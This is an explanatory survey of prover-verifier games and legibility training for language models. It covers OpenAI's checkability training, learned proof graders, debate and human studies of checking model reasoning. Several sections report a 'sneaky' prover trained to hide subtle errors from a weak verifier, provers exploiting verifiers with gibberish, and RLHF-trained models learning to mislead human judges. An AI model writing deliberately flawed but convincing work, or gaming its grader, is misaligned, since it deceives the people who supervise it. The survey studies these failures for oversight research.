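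The drawback is that each task needs its own proof system and, with these methods, its own trained model. A fixed verifier can also be unsound. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checked only the last pair. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 121122 should become 122112122121. The verifier would give any answer ending in 21 the same reward as the correct one, even if the first ten digits were wrong, so it is complete but not sound.

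Interactive proofs can also help a verifier that has too little data. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced *PAC verification* (short for "probably approximately correct") in 2021. It lets a verifier check a rule that an untrusted prover has learned from data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) explains that the aim is to avoid repeating expensive data collection and training. The verifier can estimate a rule's error rate from a fairly small random sample. It is harder to know whether a much better rule exists, so the prover has to supply evidence that none does. The prover may also have better access to data, such as being able to request the label of any example it chooses. Here too, people design the protocol by hand for a particular class of rules.

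### Learned graders for written proofs

Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary language, and nobody has a sound algorithm for checking those. An outcome reward doesn't help either, because a proof has no final answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward a proof-writing model.

Mathematicians scored a set of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a broadly sound proof with small errors or missing details earned 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one earned 0. The grader model's reward depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians' score. But a grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors in it, so a second model was trained to check whether the reported errors were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of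 the grader's analyses, as measured by the checking model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grader's scores less accurate.

The proof writer also had to grade its own work. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. For a worthless proof, the model earned 0 if it claimed the proof was perfect and up to 0.24 if it correctly explained why the proof failed. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws.

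As the writer improved, the grader had to catch subtler errors. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof, confirmed the reported errors with further checks, and used the results as new training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Using a lot of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own grader.

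The grader is not weaker than the prover. In each round, the prover started as a copy of the grader, and one final model did both jobs. The marking scheme encourages legibility by taking off marks for missing details, and the prompt asks for a solution that is easy to follow. But a strong grader may accept a step that a weaker reader couldn't follow. It may also miss the errors that the prover tends to make, since both come from the same model. The method is useful for improving proofs, but its success doesn't show that a less capable reader could check them.

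*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tries to make a learned grader stricter by running it eight times and accepting a proof only if all eight runs accept it. If each run independently has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that all eight miss it is about 6%. But if each run also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, the grader will accept that proof only 66% of the time. The rule therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness, and it doesn't help with a flaw that the grader never detects. The grader, trained from a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 82.1 on a combined measure of accuracy, well above GPT-5.5. The test used existing proofs, and a prover trained against the grader might learn to exploit its mistakes.

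### How the protocols compare

The strongest guarantees come from protocols that require someone to work out in advance how to check the task.

| Protocol | Who the verifier is | What is guaranteed | What must be known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message game | A weaker network that learns | No errors at a verifier-leading equilibrium, if a perfect rule exists | Correct answers to the training problems |
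| Multi-round or two-prover game | A weaker network that learns | A valid proof system at an approximate equilibrium, which training may not reach | Correct answers to the training problems |
| Debate | A person or a weaker model | Correct verdicts in theory, if both sides argue as well as possible | Correct answers, if the judge is a model in training |
| Self-Proving model | A fixed algorithm | Rejection of wrong answers on every input, with a small known chance of error | A sound proof system for the task |
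| PAC verification | A fixed algorithm with limited data | An accepted rule is probably close to the best in its class | The class of rules and a protocol for it |
| Learned proof grader | A model about as strong as the prover | Nothing formal | A marking scheme and proofs scored by experts |

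## Training a helpful and a sneaky prover against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the single-message game to language models. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They call this method checkability training. The prover chooses its own answer, whereas in the 2021 game it always argued for the same one. It also plays one of two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that do.

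### The players and the problems

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. According to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI pretrained the prover with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier. It then fine-tuned both models lightly on mathematical text, including derivations written by people, so the prover's solutions were fairly readable from the start. Neither model had received the extensive further training that produces a chat assistant.

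The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The problems take two to eight steps of mostly elementary arithmetic. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 similar problems generated with ChatGPT so that a shortage of data wouldn't limit training. They then split the training problems randomly and evenly between the verifier and the prover, so the verifier can't use memorized answers to score the prover's solutions.

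As with an outcome reward, only the final answer decides whether a solution counts as correct. The verifier therefore learns to accept a solution with two errors that cancel out.

The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with two prompts. Both prompts instruct the model to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky prompt adds a "dishonest mode", framed as a study aid, in which the model should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer and should not point it out.

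### One round of training

Training consists of several rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems, from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train a new verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. They freeze this verifier and train a new prover on the other half of the problems, giving it the helpful or sneaky role at random.
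4. They add the new prover's solutions to the collection and begin the next round.

Both models start every round from their original weights. Only the collection of solutions changes, so any difference between rounds comes from the solutions the verifier was trained on.

In round 0, the original prover writes all the solutions, and the wrong ones contain its ordinary mistakes. In later rounds, solutions from newer provers replace some of these, while the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Half of the solutions taken from each prover are correct.

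*CoVerRL* (2026), a later method that trains a generator and a verifier together, gives some evidence that this balance matters. In a comparison run without balancing, the verifier ended up rejecting nearly all solutions, including correct ones. According to the paper, correct solutions tend to resemble one another while wrong ones vary widely, so the verifier learned far more about wrong solutions. The comparison run also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the lack of balance may not be the only cause.

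The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. The difference between their scores determines the probability it assigns to the correct one being better:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(correct) − V(wrong)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but describes it as maximising this probability.) Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change the loss, so the researchers also add a small penalty on V² to keep the scores near zero.

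The prover learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in its assigned role. It receives a small penalty for moving far from the original model.

Training in rounds is meant to stop the sneaky prover from relying on one trick. OpenAI explains that the prover's successful tricks enter the next verifier's training data, so they no longer work and the prover has to find new ones.

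In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a small model to verify mathematical answers, then kept it fixed while using it to reward another model during training. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's rewards no longer matched GPT-4o's judgement of the same responses, because the other model had learned to fool the verifier, mostly with single symbols or gibberish. The verifier had performed well on a fixed test beforehand, so accuracy on ordinary solutions is poor evidence that a verifier will withstand a prover trained against it.

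### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability using two conditions. In this definition, the verifier's score v runs from 0 to 1:

- Completeness: on every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution by any prover in the same model family.

Classical soundness must hold for every possible prover. The researchers chose a narrower condition because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another that has a particular size, design and training method.

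Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to this version of completeness because it requires the prover to get every problem right. A model could fail some problems and still give easily checked solutions to the rest. Kim and Lee would require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

The game gives each player a utility, which it tries to maximise. Let h be the helpful prover's solution to a problem and s the sneaky prover's, and let c be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over all problems, the utilities are:

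- verifier: −½ loss(v(h), c(h)) − ½ loss(v(s), c(s))
- prover: ½ r(v(h), c(h)) + ½ r(v(s), 1 − c(s))

The verifier's loss is zero only if its score matches the solution's correctness exactly. The prover's reward r depends on that score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one). Any solution that fits the role must get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score must give a higher reward.

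By the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form part of a verifier-leading equilibrium. One direction of the proof starts from such an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss must be zero, as in the 2021 proof. The helpful prover gives only correct solutions, because these always earn more than wrong ones. The verifier must give them all a score of 1, or its loss would be above zero. If any wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would use it, which would also raise the verifier's loss.

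Conversely, suppose the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound. Then the verifier's loss is zero, and the helpful prover earns the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can do no better than write a wrong solution that the verifier rejects, so no player gains by changing its strategy.

The new theorem allows a wider range of losses and rewards than Anil and colleagues' theorem, but it still needs strong assumptions. The prover must be able to follow any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, and every problem must have at least one correct and one wrong solution. The proof also takes for granted that the verifier can reach a loss of zero. Kim and Lee make this explicit in the proof of their own version by assuming that a perfect classifier exists.

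A perfect classifier doesn't have to read the reasoning, because it could solve every problem itself and compare answers. The game would then be complete and sound even if the solutions were unreadable. The theorem doesn't require the verifier to be too weak to do this, so it doesn't explain why the prover should write clearly.

Language models also don't meet the assumptions, because they sample words from a probability distribution and can't represent every possible rule. Kirchner and colleagues present their alternating rounds of training as a way to find an approximate, local equilibrium.

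### Three rewards for the prover

The researchers tried three versions of the prover's reward, which give different weight to convincing the verifier and to fitting the role.

The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward first subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average earns its adjusted score if it fits the prover's role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

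Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, with scores of 2 (correct), 1 (wrong), 0 (wrong) and −1 (correct). Subtracting the average, 0.5, gives adjusted scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.

Under the correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward, a solution that fits the prover's role receives the verifier's score, and any other solution receives a constant penalty of −2. The third reward is the verifier's score with no roles. The researchers call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

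The same four solutions would earn the following rewards.

| Solution | Score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Under SRC, the helpful prover earns −1 for an unconvincing correct solution but can earn −0.5 for a convincing wrong one. This breaks the theorem's condition that every solution that fits the prover's role must earn more than any that doesn't. SRC also breaks the theorem's other condition, because all solutions that score below the average earn the same −1. However, a wrong solution that scores more than 1 above the average earns the helpful prover less than −1, so the most convincing errors carry the largest penalty.

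CGC fits the theorem much better, as long as no score falls below −2, but the researchers used SRC for their main results because training went better with it. With CGC, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number of steps began to rise only from round 5. It would have risen throughout if the verifiers had been getting steadily harder to fool.

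Kirchner and colleagues suspect that CGC lets the two roles develop different styles too quickly. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can do well on its training data by recognising the style, without learning to find errors. Anil and colleagues had tried to rule out the same kind of "tell" in their experiments.

To test this, the researchers trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With SRC, its score was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the researchers acknowledge that CGC might have done better with other settings or more rounds.

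With the score-only reward, each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, which showed that it had learned to exploit the verifier. The next verifier trained on correct and wrong solutions from every stage of that decline. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit this way, and they sometimes became more robust to attacks that used the other two rewards.

### Harder attacks and subtler flaws

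In the main experiment, both provers became steadily more convincing within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, then fell near the end. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. They stopped each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones.

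The sneaky prover needed more steps with each round before fewer than 10% of its answers were correct. Since the prover started from the same weights every time, this suggests that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. But sharing weights with the helpful prover could also have slowed the sneaky prover down, so the researchers trained separate, sneaky-only provers against the frozen verifiers, using each of the three rewards.

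An attack using SRC or CGC succeeded if at least 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attack succeeded if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. Attackers generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were also harder to exploit. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. When the verifier had 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, the SRC and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

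Verifiers from later rounds were also better at picking a correct solution from a large set. For each test problem, the researchers took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions by the helpful prover and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. Without equal numbers, the task would have become easier over the rounds, because the helpful prover also became more accurate. The task gets harder as the set grows, because a single wrong solution with an unusually high score is enough to cause a mistake.

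Kirchner and colleagues point out that these results don't establish soundness against every prover in the family. They didn't try many of the standard attacks on language models, but they did train the attacker for thousands of steps, which is a stricter test than only telling a model to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) used the weaker test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%. The paper notes that testing two fixed strategies can't show how often an adaptive prover would succeed.

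The flaws in the sneaky prover's solutions also changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In OpenAI's example from round 1, the sneaky prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then writes that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is all correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake.

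To measure this change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each wrong solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The errors were now confined to a smaller part of the text, where GPT-4 could still find them. In a pilot study, people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions.

At least one late solution contained obvious errors. In this solution, from the end of round 3, the prover had to count the days from 1 November to 28 February. It claimed that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 = 14, and later gave 70/75 as about 16.67. The small verifier still gave the solution a high score, so it was missing errors that most adults would notice at once.

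Kim and Lee reproduced the method with openly available models, using Llama-2-7B as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy similarly began to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores even after eight passes through the training data, so Kim and Lee stopped training. This fits OpenAI's account, in which training should end with a sneaky prover that can no longer fool the verifier.

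But the reproduction wasn't exact. Training was too slow at first, so Kim and Lee rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Without that answer, a sneaky prover has to solve the problem, at least implicitly, to reliably get it wrong. They also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, a different verifier loss and their own prompts. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a much smaller gap than in OpenAI's main experiment.

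### How small the verifier should be

Checkability training worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover by a suitable amount. Kirchner and colleagues used the same prover throughout and varied the verifier's pretraining compute. Training progressed similarly when the verifier had between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's compute.

With the verifier at 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. In one sample, a prover asked for the age of Shawna's father repeated variations of "let us define some useful concepts" many times, began to count the ages in dollars and answered 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that a verifier this weak may be fundamentally unable to check the solutions. Its scores would then give the prover no useful guidance.

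When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved many problems but wrote poorly legible solutions, and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. The researchers conjecture that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the two models are so similar. Another possible cause, suggested by the theorem, is that a verifier as capable as the prover can solve many of the problems itself, so it has less need for clear reasoning and may reward it less.

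These explanations are untested, and Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that both extremes needed different training settings. They adjusted the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, then used the same mixture for the other sizes.

Other research on weak supervisors usually treats a smaller gap as an advantage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models supervision as a game and estimates how often the supervisor wins. When the stronger player leads by 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, supervision succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, even if intermediate models help to bridge the gap. Supervising stronger systems lowers these rates further. But the study doesn't measure whether the stronger model learns to write clearly, and a capable verifier may win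 often while giving the prover little reason to do so.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up a similar game between players of equal size. They fine-tuned one copy of a model as a "sneaky generator" that inserts errors into reasoning steps, and another copy as a critic that looks for them. They wanted a better critic and didn't need the generator's solutions to be easy for a weaker reader to follow.

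### Easy problems with known answers

All the OpenAI results come from one dataset, GSM8K, whose problems are easy and have fairly standard solutions. The original prover could already solve many of them, and its fine-tuning data included some of the training problems. The researchers repeated the training with a prover that had no special preparation in mathematics and saw a similar pattern. They did not test harder mathematics or programming, where a weak verifier may need more than a short solution to follow the reasoning. The method also works only for conclusions that people can justify in words. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but would struggle to prove in writing whose it is.

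The researchers need known answers at almost every stage, to balance the verifier's training data, label its examples and decide whether a prover has played its role. One option is to train on problems with known answers and hope the clear writing carries over to other subjects, but they did not test whether it does. They also suggest replacing some of the answers with other signals, such as whether a model's separate attempts agree.

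*CoVerRL* takes this approach, treating the most common answer as correct and using the verifier to help remove unreliable labels. When its researchers froze the verifier, the labels became noisier and accuracy fell. If a model made the same mistake in most of its attempts, training would reinforce it. Even the proof grader that Shao and colleagues trained needed expert scores to get started.

The training settings also limit the conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues left most of them at the defaults used for ChatGPT. They mainly adjusted the mixture of old and new solutions, choosing it partly by whether the verifier became more robust from round to round. The rising robustness of the 1/1,000 verifier is therefore partly a result of that choice. The results for other sizes are better evidence that the effect is general, because the researchers did not tune the mixture for them. Some experiments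 ran for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps per round while others stopped early, so numbers from different experiments are not always directly comparable.

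## Whether people can check the trained solutions

Checkability training rewards a prover for convincing a small model, but its purpose is to help people check the prover's work. To test whether it does, Kirchner and colleagues asked contractors to judge solutions under a strict time limit. As the helpful prover went through more rounds of training, the contractors became better at judging its solutions. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that legibility to small models seems to transfer to people.

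### The 45-second test

In the main experiment, 75 contractors read school mathematics problems with proposed solutions and had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false. They were told to judge the whole solution, not just the answer, to overlook clumsy language, and to guess if they ran out of time. They were not allowed to use scratch paper, calculators or the internet, and they got no feedback on whether their judgments were correct. Nobody worked for more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness.

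In the sample task, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, and the problem gives the weights of four other animals by comparison with it. The contractor has to check each weight, then add the weights of all five animals and a 20-pound container to get 260 pounds.

The solutions came from the starting model, from a model trained only for correctness (after 3,000 and 7,000 steps), and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

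Contractors reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its wrong ones, but they were noticeably slower and less accurate with the model trained for correctness alone. The paper plots their average accuracy and time without printing the numbers, but according to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on this model's highly optimised solutions. Its solutions grew longer because it had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where readers most need to notice mistakes.

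Contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end of training, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible. This means the solutions from earlier rounds were harder to check than the starting model's, and later rounds restored the lost legibility. The experiment doesn't show that checkability training makes solutions more legible than the starting model's.

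The choice of problems may have affected these comparisons, because the researchers left out problems for which they had only correct or only wrong solutions, about a third in each round. A more accurate model gets more of the easy problems right every time, so its remaining problems would tend to be harder. This could explain part of the drop for the model trained for correctness alone, and it would make the helpful prover's improvement more impressive.

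### The flawed pilot

The main experiment did not include the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues had tested its solutions in an earlier pilot that gave 10 contractors one minute per solution. The contractors judged a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds.

The researchers warn that the pilot was flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy could have fallen because they grew tired or careless, even if the solutions were no harder to judge. They could also have improved with practice, which would make the real effect of the sneakier solutions larger than the measured one.

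If the decline is real, a likely reason is that each new verifier learns from the prover's earlier tricks, while people get no such training. Some of the prover's newer errors may also be harder for people to notice.

The pilot also included solutions from provers trained with the score-only reward. Over three rounds, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, so a more robust verifier may not be enough to make solutions easier for people to check. With only 10 contractors, however, the pilot could easily have missed a modest improvement.

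### From small models to people

Kirchner and colleagues base their claim of transfer on two parallels between small verifiers and people. The main experiment is their evidence that helpful solutions that are more legible to small verifiers are also more legible to people. The flawed pilot is their evidence that sneaky solutions that are harder for small verifiers to detect are also harder for people to detect.

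The second parallel is a problem for anyone who wants to supervise a model that might be dishonest. A sound human check would have to reject wrong solutions written to deceive, but the wrong solutions in the main experiment were ordinary mistakes by provers that weren't trying to deceive. The experiment also covered only one run of checkability training, with one verifier size.

The contractors were short of time, but most adults can solve these problems in a few minutes. Smaller steps and clearer wording help a reader in a hurry, but they may not help someone who lacks the knowledge to tell whether a step is valid.

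The experiment also did not measure how well people would have done if they had seen only the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, made this comparison using 40 competition-level mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading each judged eight answers without the model's reasoning and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

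By contrast, the reasoning raised small language models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to judge without thinking first. When they could think first, they reached 85.0% when shown only the answer. Reasoning seems to help most when the reader can't work out the answer independently, so text that helps a small verifier may add little for a person who can solve the problem alone.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly could not work out the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had about 25 people, who each judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The table below shows the share of wrong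 answers accepted, calculated from the paper's other figures.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | about 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76.0% | about 55% | 60.4% |
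| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | about 47% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about 2, so the reasoning carried some information. Their conclusion that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not these are correct, is therefore stronger than their results support. But people who read the full reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against clearly reduced that share, which fits the idea behind debate. The groups were small, so differences of a few points may be chance.

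Neither study used solutions from checkability training, so it is still unknown whether this training would help readers who lack the knowledge to solve a problem. People supervising a model more capable than they are would be in that position.

### Rewarding what people approve

Developers could skip the small verifier and train a model on people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then training the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. But the language model may learn to convince people without becoming more accurate.

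*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and the reward was based on only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried human tester.

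People then judged outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
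| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward model, readers judged answers less accurately than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were more convoluted but still passed people's tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the students' errors.

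Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The code did not give the reward models the stories. The language model often couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could only reward arguments that sounded good.

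Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. Chandna's team then gave a newer model the full stories and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the incomplete stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but not the whole original result.

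Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either, and added that many training systems cut off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents its training as standard practice, but they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

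The critics did not repeat the human experiments, so the finding that these particular models misled people still stands. It is unclear how often RLHF produces such models when there is enough information to reward correct answers. In a further test by Wen and colleagues, models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result that training for correctness made solutions harder to judge, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so the results could both be true.

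### Ratings, checking and understanding

Some researchers ask people to rate how clear a piece of reasoning is instead of having them look for errors. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared such ratings with how useful the same kinds of reasoning were as training data. It used four kinds of text about which events in a passage happened at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by an algorithm. For each kind, 25 people rated five examples from 1 to 5.

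| Text | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's raw reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Algorithm's derivations | 4.84 | 2.31 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages.)

The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text. Training on R1's raw reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, although people rated that reasoning the hardest to follow. The algorithm's derivations had the highest ratings for clarity but were among the least useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should let models reason in whatever form works best and write separate explanations for people. However, the texts also differed in length and detail. For example, the summaries had to be under 100 words, so a model may have learned less from them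 because they left out steps, not because they were readable.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to how well people check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked 50 people which format best helped them catch mistakes. The most popular choice was "least-to-most", which breaks a problem into simpler subproblems, but people most often reported errors that weren't there when using this format. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best overall, though more people said they preferred a format that sets out a plan first. OpenAI's contractors only marked solutions true or false, so some may have rejected a wrong solution because of an error that wasn't there.

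In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), readers said that long chains of thought were repetitive and poorly structured, and that it was hard to connect premises to conclusions when the model went back to correct itself. Some searched the web to check claims, which OpenAI's contractors were not allowed to do.

A reader who can follow every step may still misunderstand how the model used the text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones, and compared their answers with measurements of what changed when the text was altered. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time.

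## The accuracy cost and the use of a separate translator

By the end of checkability training, OpenAI's helpful prover wrote legible solutions but solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy the legibility tax. Kim and Lee tried to eliminate this loss by having one model find the answer and a second model, the translator, write the solution that the verifier checks.

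### A performance tax

Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, for the idea of a tax. Jan Leike, who wrote the post, later co-wrote the OpenAI paper. The post defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and distinguishes between lost performance, development expenses and delays before release. It doesn't use the phrase "legibility tax", which refers to a loss of performance.

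Leike suggests measuring such a loss by how much extra computation the aligned model needs to match the original. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it makes 1.3 attempts on average, so the tax is 30%. (The post gives 40%, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

The acceptable tax depends on what the model is for. Leike argues that even 10% might be too much for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. But a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost could be acceptable for a model that does alignment research, because it isn't competing for customers.

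### OpenAI's measurement

According to Kim and Lee, OpenAI's game-trained prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this result as half the improvement that came from training only for correctness. Together, these figures suggest that the starting model solved roughly 40%.

The size of the gap depends partly on when training stopped. Kirchner and colleagues could have compared the helpful prover with an earlier version of the correctness-only model, which was less accurate but more legible, but they didn't know of a principled way to choose that version. The helpful prover was becoming more accurate in later rounds, so more training might have narrowed the gap further. Sharing weights with the sneaky prover may also have limited its accuracy.

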